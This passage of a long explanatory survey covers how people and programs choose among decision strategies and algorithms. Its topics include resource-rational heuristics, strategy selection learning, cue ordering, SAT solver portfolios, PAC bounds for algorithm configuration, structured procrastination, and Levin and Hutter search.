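| Higher stakes | Less SAT-TTB, more SAT-TTB+ | The same |
| One outcome much likelier than the rest | More Take The Best | The same |
| Outcomes about equally likely | Mostly SAT-TTB+ | Often gambled without looking |
| Free clicks | Usually Weighted Additive | More often SAT-TTB+ |
| Higher fees, from 1 point to 8 | Less Take The Best and SAT-TTB+, more SAT-TTB | The same |

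These are changes in averages over many people, and some were small. Raising the stakes changed the use of SAT-TTB by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. On individual trials, people often used a different strategy from the model. Agreement between the two was 0.16 for the four main strategies, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The results are good evidence that people as a group respond to costs and stakes, but much weaker evidence that any one person picks the best heuristic for a given problem.

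### How far people fell short

Participants earned 57.1% as many points as the model. Krueger and colleagues also compared the quality of the gambles people chose, leaving out the fees, and got 60.9%. They divided this second gap into four parts:

| Source of the gap | Share |
|---|---|
| Using a different strategy from the model | 63.0% |
| Possible costs of clicking beyond the fee | 23.0% |
| Carrying out the right strategy imperfectly | 7.2% |
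| Not picking the best gamble, given what they had seen | 6.8% |

More than half of the largest part came from trials on which people should have checked something but gambled without looking. About one participant in six did this on most trials. Excluding them raises the figure from 60.9% to 71.2%. Some of them may have wanted to finish quickly, in which case their behavior would reflect how much they cared about the bonus more than their ability to find heuristics.

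How to interpret the second row depends on whether the fee is the only reason to avoid a click. If it is, then people seem to have made a mistake by clicking 3.8 fewer times per trial than the model. But moving the mouse and remembering numbers also take effort. The model clicks as little as people do if 2.1 points are added to the fee for each click. The researchers can't tell whether people were avoiding effort equivalent to about that many points or just looking too little. According to the 2022 abstract, people tend to collect too little information. *Identifying Resource-Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2024), the published version, says only in its abstract that people's choice of strategy doesn't always make full use of the environment's structure.

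Lieder's dissertation reports that human decision-making is on average "at most 88% as resource-rational as it could be". The figure is an upper bound, as expected from this method, because the derived heuristics may not be quite the best, and a better benchmark would lower people's score. The 57.1% from the later experiment is well below this bound.

Both numbers depend on the tasks and on how the payoffs are set, so neither measures human rationality in general. In the large experiment, payoffs averaged zero, so someone who gambled at random would have earned nothing on average. In the 2017 experiment, every payoff was positive, so even random gambling would have earned a fair fraction of the maximum.

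### Who pays for the computation

To derive a heuristic for one environment, Krueger and colleagues' program tried 500 sets of weights and tested each on 10,000 simulated decisions. That's 5 million decisions per environment and 250 million for all 50. Each participant made only 20 decisions, in a task that took about ten minutes. A participant who used the program's method, at one simulated decision per second, would have needed 58 days to find a heuristic for one environment.

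The researchers also gave the program information that an agent usually lacks: which computations were possible, what each one cost, and how the payoffs were distributed. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes an exact model of the agent's own thinking. So the derivation shows which heuristic would serve an agent well in a given environment, but not how the agent could acquire it. Krueger and colleagues leave that question to future research.

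The best reply is that an agent doesn't need to solve the meta-level process, because it can learn an approximate solution. It starts with a rough estimate of what different thoughts are worth and adjusts the estimate when its decisions turn out well or badly. Callaway and colleagues credit this suggestion to Russell and Wefald, and Lieder reports experiments in which people gradually make better use of their time in this way. (Engineers have applied the idea to language models too, by rewarding reasoning that makes the right answer more likely and charging for its length, as Oh and Gobet (2025) describe in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*.)

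Learning can take much less computation than the figure of 5 million suggests. In choosing which option to think about, the four-weight method usually came close to the best policy in fewer than ten rounds of 1,000 practice decisions each. The learned weights also carried over to similar problems. Callaway and colleagues trained one set on problems with 20 cities and used it successfully on problems with 10 and 30. An agent that faces thousands of related decisions could make up for the computation it uses to learn this way.

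But the method learned quickly because its designers had already worked out which three quantities to combine. Callaway and colleagues also trained a standard deep-learning method without those quantities on more than 200,000 decisions. It earned 0.58, less than one-step reasoning earned with no training. An agent that learns what its thoughts are worth therefore needs a good way to describe them first, and finding one may take most of the effort. The quantities can also be slow to calculate. The time needed to calculate exactly the gain from knowing everything grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

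People may choose a whole strategy before they start, rather than estimate the value of each thought separately. Krueger and colleagues see signs of this in the large experiment, where people waited 2.9 seconds before their first click and only 0.8 seconds before each later one, and those who waited longer at the start went on to click less. People who choose this way have far less to learn, because they only need to know how well each of a few familiar strategies tends to work.

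## Learning which known strategy to use

A person who already knows several strategies can learn which ones work by using them and recording how well each one does. In *SSL*, Rieskamp and Otto (2006) turned this idea into a theory called strategy selection learning. In this theory, the person has an expectancy for each strategy, a number that represents how well she expects it to do. She is more likely to choose a strategy with a higher expectancy, and each time she uses one, she adds the payoff to its expectancy.

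### Adding up payoffs

If *q*(*i*) is the expectancy of strategy *i*, the model has two main rules:

**chance of choosing *i* = *q*(*i*) ÷ sum of the expectancies of all the strategies**

**new *q*(*i*) = old *q*(*i*) + payoff, if she used *i***

The expectancies of the strategies she didn't use stay the same. Her starting expectancies are

***q*(*i*) = payoff for a correct answer × *w* × *β*(*i*)**

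Here *β*(*i*) is the share of her initial preference that goes to strategy *i*, and *w* determines how much experience it takes to change her preferences. If losses push an expectancy below a tiny positive number, the model resets it to that number, so she never gives up on a strategy completely.

Suppose a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and *w* is 10. A person starts with a 60% preference for weighing all the cues and a 40% preference for Take The Best. Her first three choices might go like this:

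| Trial | Expectancy of Take The Best | Expectancy of weighing all cues | Chance of using Take The Best | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 40% | Weighs all cues, wrong |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 44% | Uses Take The Best, right |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 50% | Uses Take The Best, right |
| After 3 | 60 | 50 | 55% | |

Each trial takes one random draw and one addition. The person doesn't deliberate about how to choose a strategy, so she avoids the regress of deciding how to decide. But her preferences become harder to change as the payoffs add up. Once she has an expectancy of 500 for each strategy, another correct answer raises the chance of using the same strategy again by only half a percentage point.

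### How fast people change strategies

Rieskamp and Otto tested the theory in two kinds of environment. In one, the most reliable cue is decisive, so Take The Best does better. In the other, several weaker cues can outweigh it, so adding up the weighted cues does better. *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2017) describes one of the experiments, in which people made 168 choices between two investments and got feedback after each. The right strategy for the environment led to the correct choice 92% of the time, and the wrong one 58%. When the two strategies favored different investments, people gradually made more choices that fit Take The Best in the first environment and fewer in the second.

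An alternative theory is that people estimate the costs and benefits of each strategy before they start. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, tested this by reanalysing an experiment by Ben Newell and colleagues, in which 24 people answered 180 questions about which of two companies' shares would do better. A correct answer earned 7 pence, and each of six cues cost 1 penny. Someone who bought every cue could keep at most 1 penny per question, while someone who guessed without buying any cues would earn 3.5 pence on average.

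Anyone who worked this out would have used few cues from the beginning. But according to Rieskamp's estimates, 14 of the 24 people initially preferred to weigh all the cues. Newell and colleagues thought that by the end, 11 people were probably using Take The Best and nine were weighing the evidence. The initial preference was more reasonable than it seems, because someone weighing cues can stop once the remaining ones can't change her answer.

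Rieskamp also reanalysed an experiment by Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer in which the environment changed after 80 choices for half the participants. This table shows how many people's choices fit the better strategy in the second half:

| Environment in the second half | Same environment in the first half | Other environment in the first half |
|---|---|---|
| Best cue decisive | 77% | 65% |
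| Several cues matter | 70% | 27% |

A person who has done well with Take The Best expects it to keep working, so she rarely tries weighing the cues instead and rarely sees that this now works better. In Rieskamp's simulation, she did not become more likely to weigh the cues until about 100 choices after the point where the experiment ended.

Real people changed faster than that, so Rieskamp tried a version in which old payoffs fade by 7% per trial. A payoff of 100 points is then worth about 50 after ten trials. This version matched the average speed of change better but didn't predict individual choices any more accurately. After a penalty for the extra parameter, the version without forgetting was better for 90 of the 120 participants.

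Erev and Barron (2005), in *On Adaptation, Maximization, and Reinforcement Learning Among Cognitive Strategies*, proposed a similar model called RELACS. It also learns which strategies have earned high payoffs, but it gives older payoffs less weight and is designed for simpler tasks, in which people repeatedly choose between two options and see the payoff immediately. Erev and Barron wanted to explain why practice doesn't always lead people to the better option. For example, a person may soon learn to prefer a button that always gives 11 points to one that always gives 10. If the better button instead gives 1 or 21 points with equal chance, her choices will be closer to random, even though its average payoff is the same.

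### Using features of the problem

Both models learn which strategy works best on average. This is a problem if different strategies suit different problems in the same environment. Lieder and Griffiths proposed that people learn to predict how well each strategy will do from features of the problem, such as its length. For each strategy, their model predicts the payoff and the running time separately, and combines them:

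**predicted value = predicted payoff − cost per second × predicted time**

Each prediction is a weighted sum of the features. If the outcome is either right or wrong, the model converts the sum into a probability. After using a strategy, the agent adjusts the weights to fit the result. The agent treats each second of thinking as a loss equal to its estimate of how much it usually earns per second, because it gives up that amount while it thinks.

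Suppose a shopkeeper checks bills for mistakes. The shopkeeper earns 10 points for a correct verdict and loses 0.1 points for each second spent. Adding up a bill takes 2 seconds per item and always gives the right verdict. A rough estimate takes 5 seconds, and its chance of being right is 90% minus one percentage point per item.

| Items on the bill | Value of adding up | Value of estimating |
|---|---|---|
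| 5 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 30 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

If half her bills have five items and half have 30, she earns an average of 6.5 points per bill by always adding up, 6.75 by always estimating, and 7.25 by choosing between them based on the bill's length.

She can also choose well for a bill of 30 items even if she has only seen bills of five, ten and 20, because she has learned how time and accuracy change with length and can extend the pattern. This works only if the pattern continues. If she starts losing her place in bills of more than 25 items, her prediction for adding up will be too optimistic.

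An agent that always picked the strategy with the highest predicted value might never discover that another one was better. In Lieder and Griffiths's model, the agent therefore draws a set of weights for each strategy at random from those that are plausible given its experience, and picks the strategy with the highest value predicted by those weights. If the agent has little experience of a strategy, the draws vary widely, so it sometimes rates that strategy highest and tries it again.

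### Experiments that separate the models

Lieder and Griffiths taught 100 people two ways to sort a list of numbers. Cocktail sort goes back and forth through the list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Merge sort combines short sorted lists into longer ones. People practised on 11 lists of up to 32 numbers, then chose a method for each of 18 new lists. Twelve of these were longer than any practice list, with between 49 and 64 numbers.

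| Type of list | Faster method | How often people chose merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| Long, nearly in reverse order | Merge sort | 82% |
| Long, nearly sorted | Cocktail sort | 30% |
| Short, nearly sorted | Cocktail sort | 27% |

Overall, 83% of people adapted their choices to the type of list, and so did the feature-based model in 70.5% of simulations. Strategy selection learning and RELACS instead favoured cocktail sort for every list, because it had been faster on most of the practice lists. An older model called SCADS, which learns preferences for categories of problem, adapted its choices in 59% of simulations, but only when the researchers gave it categories designed for this experiment.

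This is strong evidence that people use features, but weaker evidence that they learn weights from experience. The participants knew every step of both methods, and someone who understands cocktail sort can work out that a reversed list will need a lot of swaps without timing the sort.

In another experiment, 100 people each made 100 decisions about which of two companies should get a loan. Take The Best and weighted adding disagreed on every decision, and each was right half the time. People's choices agreed with the appropriate strategy on 76% of decisions, rising from 70% in the first ten to 80% in the last ten. The feature-based model also beat chance, while strategy selection learning and RELACS didn't. But 73% of people's choices already agreed with the appropriate strategy on the first decision, so people must have had some of this ability before the experiment.

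People also learned how much to think. When Lieder and Griffiths made deliberation a waste of time, people went from looking at payoffs on 37% of problems to 19%, and they earned more per second. In another experiment, small bets became the only way to win points, and people went from examining 49% of those bets to 59%. Neither earlier model reproduced all the main changes in either experiment.

On Rieskamp and Otto's data, however, strategy selection learning fits better, with a mean squared error of 0.0018 compared with 0.0043 for the feature-based model. Lieder and Griffiths reply that this fit depends on assuming that people had only two strategies. Strategy selection learning probably also fits better because each participant saw only problems that favoured the same strategy, so learning from features had no advantage.

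### Learning the order of cues

An agent can also use feedback to tune a strategy. Finding the best order of cues for Take The Best is NP-hard, but a simple rule might still find a good order. Anja Dieckmann and Peter Todd tested several such rules in 2004. According to Rieskamp, one rule that did well keeps a tally of each cue's correct and incorrect decisions.

In one version of the rule, a cue gains a point when it decides a question correctly and loses one when it decides wrongly. The agent then ranks the cues by points, keeping tied cues in their current order. In the earlier example with three cues and ten questions, the agent starts with the order C, B, A, which would get eight questions right if it never changed.

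1. C decides question 1 and gets it wrong, so it drops to last place.
2. A decides questions 2 to 4 correctly and moves to first place.
3. C decides questions 5 and 6 correctly and overtakes B. The order is now A, C, B, which is the best possible.
4. C decides question 7 correctly, and B decides questions 8 to 10 correctly. B now has three points and C has two, so the order becomes A, B, C.

The agent gets nine questions right. It finds the best order after six questions but doesn't keep it. If the same ten questions kept coming up in a random sequence, B and C would gain points at the same average rate and keep changing places. The agent would alternate between an order that gets nine out of ten right and one that gets all ten.

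A cue near the end of the order rarely determines the choice, so the agent learns little about it, just as it learns little about a strategy it rarely uses. How much this matters depends on the environment. It would matter little for the German cities, where a random order did nearly as well on average as ordering the cues by validity.

People may not learn cue validities at all. In experiments Rieskamp cites, the importance people gave to cues often corresponded best to how strongly each cue correlated with the right answer. People may also get a cue order from someone else. In Newell's shares experiment, for example, the researchers told people the order after 60 questions and again after 120. Critics say that the complexity of simple heuristics is hidden in the calculation of the cue order. Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig (2010) respond in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*,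 partly by discussing ways to order cues without individual learning.

### Several strategies or one adjustable process

Some psychologists, including Newell, Michael Lee and Tarrant Cummins, doubt that people switch between separate strategies. They suggest that people use a single process, collecting evidence until one option is far enough ahead, and adjust how big this lead must be.

Suppose she compares companies A and B using cues with validities of 80%, 75% and 75%. The first favours A and the other two favour B. A standard way to measure the strength of a cue with validity *v* is ln(*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)), which gives 1.39 for the first cue and 1.10 for each of the others. If she needs a lead of 1, she chooses A after one cue, as Take The Best would. If she needs a lead of 2, she looks at all three cues, finds B ahead by 0.81 and chooses B. An observer might mistake this change in her threshold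 for a change of strategy.

The same calculation offers another explanation of the loan experiment. On half the decisions, one reliable cue appeared with several unreliable ones. A 90% cue has a strength of 2.20, while the five strongest unreliable cues, with validities from 53% to 63%, add up to only 1.54. On other decisions, all the cues were reliable, and two with validities of 87% and 85% have a combined strength of 3.64, more than the 2.94 of a 95% cue. A person who always added up strengths would seem to use Take The Best on the first kind of decision and weighted adding on the second. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that participants might have succeeded with one strategy, and rely on their other experiments for evidence that people use features.

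How hard the learning problem is depends on which side of the dispute is right. A person with one process only has to adjust a threshold, and because nearby thresholds usually lead to similar choices, she can learn something about the others from trying one. In strategy selection learning, success with one strategy gives her no information about the rest.

Choices alone often can't settle the question, but other data could:

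- **When people keep looking.** In Newell's experiment, a third of people always stopped at the first cue that distinguished the two companies, and the rest stopped there 70% of the time. If they continued mainly when that cue was weak, they were probably using a threshold. If its strength made no difference, they were probably switching strategies.
- **How individuals change.** A person who gradually raises her threshold should pass through intermediate amounts of search, while a person who switches strategies should jump. Researchers need to look at individuals, because many sudden jumps at different times produce a smooth average.
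- **Whether extra cues have any effect.** If a person really stops at the best cue, contradictory cues further down shouldn't make her less confident.

Dummel's thesis, *Cognitive Processes Underlying Heuristic Decision Making*, includes studies of this last kind. One of its articles, "Additional information is not ignored" (Dummel, Rummel and Voss, 2016), counts against the strictest version of Take The Best, in which the remaining cues have no effect. It doesn't rule out a toolbox, since a person might notice a cue in front of her and still not use it to choose.

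Both sides can also make their models fit better by adding flexibility. Rieskamp compared only two strategies and found that many people switched to Take The Best when the environment changed to favour it, whereas Bröder and Schiffer's original analysis included three more and found no such switch. In *Challenging some common beliefs*, Bröder and Newell (2008) also question the toolbox assumption that weighing cues takes much more mental effort than using a simpler strategy. If the difference is small, people have less reason to keep a separate simple strategy for cases where all the cues are already in front of them.

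### What the learner needs to start with

Selection by feedback works only if the agent already has a list of strategies. To simulate choices between gambles, Lieder and Griffiths gave their model ten strategies from earlier research, and in some experiments they also let it choose at random or skip the problem. The model could learn when to use each strategy, but it couldn't create new ones. In strategy selection learning, the agent also starts with initial preferences, and Rieskamp says the theory doesn't explain where these preferences come from.

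The feature-based model also needs useful features. For sorting, the researchers supplied the length of the list and the number of places where a number is followed by a smaller one. The model could choose among these features and their combinations, but someone first had to think of counting those places. Computer scientists face the same problem when they train a program to pick the fastest algorithm. Computing features takes time as well. In the simulation of Rieskamp and Otto's experiment, the model read the validity of every cue before deciding whether to use Take The Best, which uses up some of the time the heuristic is supposed to save.

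Finally, the agent needs frequent feedback. Before simulating one experiment on gambles, Lieder and Griffiths let their model practise on 1,440 problems. A shopkeeper can check that many bills in a few weeks, but a person saving for retirement makes one decision a year and may wait decades to find out whether it was good. Hertwig and colleagues ask whether people can instead adapt by picking up patterns in their environment without feedback. That could help the saver learn which facts tend to go together, but she would still need a way to tell which strategy uses them well.

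## Dividing computing time among candidate algorithms

A puzzle-solving program gets feedback much faster than a person saving for retirement. It can try an algorithm on thousands of practice problems overnight, and it can stop one algorithm halfway through a problem and switch to another. Computer scientists have used these abilities to design methods for dividing computing time among candidate algorithms. For some of these methods, they can prove how much time the agent loses by not knowing the best candidate in advance.

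An agent with a set of algorithms and a stream of problems needs a rule that picks an algorithm for each problem. The computer scientist John Rice named this task in *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (1975). Since no algorithm is best on every possible problem (the "no free lunch" result), the rule has to use features of the problem, such as its size. According to *Algorithm Selection with Zero Domain Knowledge via Text Embeddings* (2026), Rice thought that finding good features was one of the most important and least understood parts of the task.

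### Predicting run times

The best-known early success was SATzilla, a program for the satisfiability problem, or SAT. A SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false", and the task is to find out whether any assignment of true and false meets all of them. Checking 140 beliefs for contradictions is one example. SAT is NP-complete, and solvers differ enormously in how long they take on the same problem.

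Most users simply tested every solver on some typical problems and kept the one with the best average. Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011), in *SATzilla*, call this "winner-take-all" and point out that it wastes solvers that are poor on average but excellent on particular problems. SATzilla instead keeps a *portfolio* of solvers and chooses among them as follows:

1. It runs two solvers briefly, in case the problem is easy.
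2. It computes features of the problem, such as the number of conditions per variable and how much progress a short trial search makes. If this takes too long, it uses a fixed backup solver.
3. It predicts each remaining solver's run time from the features.
4. It runs the solver with the shortest predicted time, and moves to the next if that one crashes.

SATzilla's predictions are weighted sums of features and products of features, with weights fitted to practice problems. People choose strategies in a similar way in Lieder and Griffiths's model, but SATzilla predicts the logarithm of the run time, because a few runs that last for days would otherwise dominate the fit. It also leaves some solvers out of the portfolio, since the harm from wrong predictions about a solver that is rarely best can outweigh the benefit of including it.

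SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition. *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT* (Nikolić, 2011) describes SATzilla as hard to understand or modify. The paper proposes finding the practice problems most similar to each new problem and using a solver that did well on them.

### Solver selection today

Researchers now compare a selector with two standards. The single best solver is the one with the best average time, and the virtual best solver is an imaginary one that picks the fastest solver for each problem. If the single best solver averages 100 seconds, the virtual best 20 and the selector 36, the selector has closed 80% of the gap between the two standards.

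Selectors can close much of the gap between the single best solver and the virtual best solver. *Instance-Aware Algorithm Selection for Maximum Clique via a Dual-Channel Graph Neural Architecture* (2025) tested a selector on finding the largest group of mutually connected members in a network. The single best solver took about 201 seconds, and the selector was 8.27 times as fast. On highly structured networks, the selector reduced the share of runs that timed out from 29% to 5%, although the virtual best solver still did better.

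Choosing features remains the hard part of building a selector. According to *GraphBench* (2025), the leading selectors for SAT still use features that experts designed by hand. Alternatives include neural networks that take the problem's structure as input, and ZeroFolio, from the paper on text embeddings. ZeroFolio gives the raw problem file, as plain text, to an existing language-processing model, which turns it into a list of numbers. ZeroFolio then picks solvers that did well on problems with similar numbers. On the three sets of problems with published results, it came within 6–9% of AutoFolio, an established selector.

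A selector also adds less when a single solver improves until it is nearly always close to the best. Kissat won all the main tracks of the 2024 SAT competition, according to *Advancing Stochastic 3-SAT Solvers by Dissipating Oversatisfied Constraints* (2025), though that doesn't make it the fastest on every problem.

### Running solvers in turn

An agent with no features and no practice problems can still avoid the worst outcomes by alternating between solvers. Suppose solver A needs 10 seconds for a problem and solver B needs three hours. The agent doesn't know this, so it runs them in turn, a millisecond each. A finishes after a total of 20 seconds, because B has also run for 10 seconds by then. With *n* solvers, the total is at most about *n* times the fastest solver's time.

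Losing a factor of two is a bad deal if the solvers are similar. If A needs 10 seconds and B needs 12, the agent would do better to pick either one and stick with it. But it's a very good deal if run times vary a lot. Suppose A takes 10 seconds on half of all problems and 10,000 seconds on the rest, and B is fast exactly where A is slow:

| Method | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Always use A, or always use B | 5,005 |
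| Predict the faster solver, right 90% of the time | 1,009 |
| Run both in turn | 20 |
| Predict, and give the favoured solver three quarters of the time | 16 |
| Always know the faster solver | 10 |

A selector that is right 90% of the time does 50 times worse than running both, because its rare mistakes take so long. It must be right about 99.9% of the time to do as well. *Probe-Based Routing for Join Optimizer Selection* (2026) describes the same difficulty in databases, where one slow choice can account for much of the total time even if most choices are right. The agent does best here by combining the two methods, so that a good prediction saves time and a bad one wastes only 40 seconds.

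The term "algorithm portfolio" originally meant running several algorithms in parallel like this. Xu and colleagues report that Huberman, Lukose and Hogg introduced the term in 1997.

Running candidates in turn works only if the agent can recognise success. When a SAT solver finds an assignment, the agent can check that it satisfies the formula. But two heuristics for choosing a savings plan would both finish within seconds, and the agent couldn't tell which answer was better unless it had seen how the heuristics do on other problems.

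### How many practice problems are enough

Many algorithms have settings that someone has to choose. CPLEX, a commercial optimisation program, has 135 of them, and according to its manual, users "may need to experiment". In *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*, Gupta and Roughgarden (2015) worked out how much experimenting is enough.

One of their examples is packing a bag with a size limit so that the total value is as high as possible. A simple heuristic gives each item the score

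**value ÷ size^ρ**

and packs items in order of score, skipping any that no longer fit. If ρ is 0, it packs the most valuable items first. If ρ is 1, it goes by value per unit of size.

Here are two invented problems, each with a bag of size 10. The first has an item of size 10 worth 60, and two items of size 5 worth 40 and 35. The second has an item of size 10 worth 60, and an item of size 1 worth 10.

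| ρ | Value packed, first problem | Value packed, second problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 75 | 60 |
| 1 | 75 | 10 |

The in-between setting gets the best result on both. An agent could find such a setting by trying many values of ρ on practice problems and keeping the one with the best average, but with few problems it might pick a value that was merely lucky. Gupta and Roughgarden apply a standard result from learning theory, which says that the averages are reliable if the number of practice problems, *m*, is at least

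***c* × (*H* ÷ *ε*)² × (*d* + ln(1 ÷ *δ*))**

- *H* is the highest possible score on a problem.
- *ε* is the largest acceptable error in any heuristic's average.
- *δ* is the acceptable chance that the sample is misleading.
- *d* measures how varied the family of heuristics is.
- *c* is a fixed constant.

With this many problems, the heuristic that did best on them is within 2*ε* of the best in the family, except with probability *δ*. The problems must be drawn independently from the same source as the ones the agent will meet later.

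The quantity *d*, called the pseudo-dimension, measures how varied a family of heuristics is. Suppose we choose a few problems and set a target score for each. If the family is varied enough, then for every subset of these problems, it contains a heuristic that beats the targets on exactly that subset and misses the rest. *d* is the largest number of problems for which this is possible. Two problems allow four patterns of success and failure, so they require at least four heuristics, and *d* problems require at least 2^*d*. A family of 1,000 heuristics therefore has a *d* of at most 9.

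The infinitely many values of ρ produce only finitely many different sets of packings. As ρ rises, any two items swap places in the ranking at most once. With *s* problems of *n* items each, there are at most (*sn*)² pairs, so the range of ρ splits into at most (*sn*)² + 1 intervals, and all values in an interval give the same packings. Producing all 2^*s* patterns would require at least 2^*s* intervals. With 100 items per problem, this is impossible once *s* reaches 23, so *d* is at most 22. With 1,000 items, *d* is at most 29.

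If the agent accepts an error of 5% of the highest score and a 5% chance of failure, the bound for 100 items is about 400 × 25 × *c*, or 10,000*c* problems. Halving the accepted error quadruples this number, while making failure ten times less likely adds only about 9%.

By the same counting, the agent needs to try only one value from each interval. A plain grid of values is riskier, because two very close settings can still rank items differently and result in completely different bags.

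Gupta and Roughgarden think their result partly justifies how the US Federal Communications Commission chose a heuristic for an auction of broadcasting licences, which was under way in 2016 and expected to raise over $20 billion. The greedy heuristic favoured valuable stations and penalised those that interfered with many others. The designers decided how to weigh value against interference by trial and error on made-up problems. For such a simple family of heuristics, a reasonable number of trials is enough, as long as the made-up problems resemble the real ones.

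The bound limits the number of problems, not the computing time, and the difference matters when the score is a run time. If a run can last a day and the agent wants averages accurate to 10 seconds, then (*H* ÷ *ε*)² is about 75 million, and the agent could spend a day on each problem.

### Putting off the slow runs

Suppose an algorithm has ten configurations, or choices of settings. One solves every problem in a second, and the other nine each take a day. An agent that starts by running a random configuration to the end has a 90% chance of losing a day. It can then use that run's time as a limit for the others, but that first limit may be far too long. In *Efficiency Through Procrastination*, Kleinberg, Leyton-Brown and Lucier (2017) showed that the widely used configuration methods share this weakness.

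Their own method, *structured procrastination*, takes its name from the philosopher John Perry's advice to get things done by doing them in order to avoid something worse. Each configuration has a queue of practice problems, each with a time limit that starts very low. The method then repeats these steps:

1. Pick the configuration with the lowest average run time so far, counting a run that hit its limit as if it had finished there.
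2. Run it on the next problem in its queue.
3. If it finishes, record the time and add new problems to the queue as needed.
4. If it doesn't finish, double the limit for that problem and send the problem to the back of the queue.

The user can stop the method at any time. It then returns the configuration that has had the most running time, because the one with the best average so far might have had only a few lucky runs.

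Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with three configurations and 1,000 problems. C1 always takes 10 milliseconds. C2 takes 11 on 99% of problems and 1,000 on the rest. C3 takes 5 on 80%, 100 on another 10% and 1,000 on the last 10%. Their true averages are 10, 20.89 and 114. With time limits, the averages look like this:

| Limit (ms) | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 5.6 |
| 16 | 10 | 11.05 | 7.2 |
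| 32 | 10 | 11.21 | 10.4 |

At first, every run hits its limit, so the three look the same. When the limit reaches 8, C3 starts finishing most problems and looks best, so the method runs only C3. The problems C3 can't finish collect in its queue until no others are left. The method then has to run them with limits of 16 and 32, which raises C3's average past 8, so the method runs C1 and C2 again. C1 now finishes every problem in 10 milliseconds. The method gives C1 more and more of the time, which in effect is a search for rare problems on which C1 is very slow.

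No method can rule out such problems quickly. If a configuration takes a year on one problem in a million, the agent has to run about a million problems to notice. The guarantee therefore ignores a small share of the slowest runs. A configuration is (*ε*, *δ*)-optimal if one can choose a time limit that it exceeds on at most a share *δ* of problems, such that its average with that limit is at most 1 + *ε* times the best configuration's true average. With high probability, the method returns such a configuration after a time proportional to

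**number of configurations × best average run time ÷ (*ε*² × *δ*)**

apart from a logarithmic factor. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that in the worst case, no method can achieve the same guarantee in less time than this formula, up to a constant. The user doesn't set *δ*, which shrinks the longer the method runs.

It's important to let *δ* get small, because an agent that stopped the method early could end up with C3, whose true average is more than 11 times the best. C3 is (0, 0.2)-optimal, since with a limit of 5 milliseconds it exceeds the limit on only 20% of problems and averages 5 milliseconds.

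The guarantee can also be very loose. With *ε* = 0.2, *δ* = 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires nearly 24 hours of running time in this example, while running all three configurations on all 1,000 problems would take 145 seconds. The method doesn't use the fact that there are only 1,000 problems, and the theorem allows for much worse cases. The method is more useful when some configurations are too slow to test fully.

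If there are too many configurations to try, the agent can test a random sample. It then aims to come close to the best configuration outside, say, the fastest 1%, rather than the best overall. A sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one configuration from that fastest 1%.

Later work improved the method. *LeapsAndBounds* (2018) has a simpler procedure with a better worst-case bound, and it finished significantly faster when its designers used both to configure a SAT solver. *Procrastinating with Confidence* (2019) is designed to adapt to easier cases, where the original method would still run every configuration often enough to detect subtle differences. *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (2023) replaces the average run time with the utility of getting an answer after a given time. This suits a bounded agent better because a ten-year run adds ten times as much to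 an average as a one-year run, even though both answers usually come too late to be useful.

### Searching through all programs

In 1973, the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a search that doesn't need anyone to supply the candidates, because its candidates are all possible programs. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) explains how it works.

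Levin search runs all programs in parallel and gives each program that is *l* bits long 2^−*l* of the time. These shares add up to no more than 1 if the programs are written in a code where no program is the beginning of another. The search checks each answer a program produces and stops at the first correct one.

A 20-bit program gets one step in every 2^20, or about one in a million. If it needs 1,000 steps, including the check, it finishes after at most about a billion steps in total. Here is the same calculation for longer programs, on a computer that does a billion steps per second:

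| Length of program | Time until it has had 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 second |
| 40 bits | 13 days |
| 60 bits | 36,500 years |

Sixty bits is less than eight characters of ordinary text, so the search can find few useful programs. But the factor of 2^*l* depends only on the program, not on the problem. If a fast 20-bit method exists for factoring numbers, Levin search is about a million times slower than that method, whether the numbers are small or huge. In theory, Levin search is slower than the best program by only a constant factor, and nobody has to know what that program is.

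A program's length depends on the language it is written in. An agent that gives short codes to the operations it often needs might shorten a program from 40 bits to 20, and so cut the search from 13 days to a second. Most of the work is then finding the right language. Searches that use language models to propose programs get a similar advantage by trying plausible programs first. Hutter notes that researchers have solved some fairly difficult machine-learning problems by applying Levin search carefully.

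### Hutter's algorithm

Levin search needs a quick way to check answers, and some problems don't have one. For example, the obvious way to check the product of two large matrices (tables of numbers) is to multiply them again, which takes as long as the original task.

Hutter's algorithm looks for a proof that a program is correct, so that it doesn't have to check the program's answers. It starts from any program that does the job, however slowly, and divides the computer's time among three processes:

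- **10% goes to listing proofs.** The process writes out every possible proof in order of length. It keeps those which show that some program always gives the same answers as the original and never takes longer than a stated time bound.
- **10% goes to computing the time bounds** for the input in question, with larger shares for shorter programs.
- **80% goes to running the program with the lowest bound so far.** The process allows it 1 step, then starts again with 2, 4, 8 and so on, switching whenever a better program turns up.

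For any program *p* that has such a proof, the total time is at most

**5 × (time bound of *p*) + *d* × (time to compute that bound) + *c***

The factor of 5 comes from the last process. Its final attempt may allow up to twice the steps *p* needs, and its earlier attempts add up to almost as many, so it uses up to four times the necessary steps. Because it gets only 80% of the computing time, the total is up to 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 times the necessary steps.

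Nobody knows whether any method can multiply *n*-by-*n* matrices in a number of steps proportional to *n*² log *n*. If such a method exists and can be proved to work, Hutter's algorithm, which anyone could write down today, is at most about five times slower on large enough matrices.

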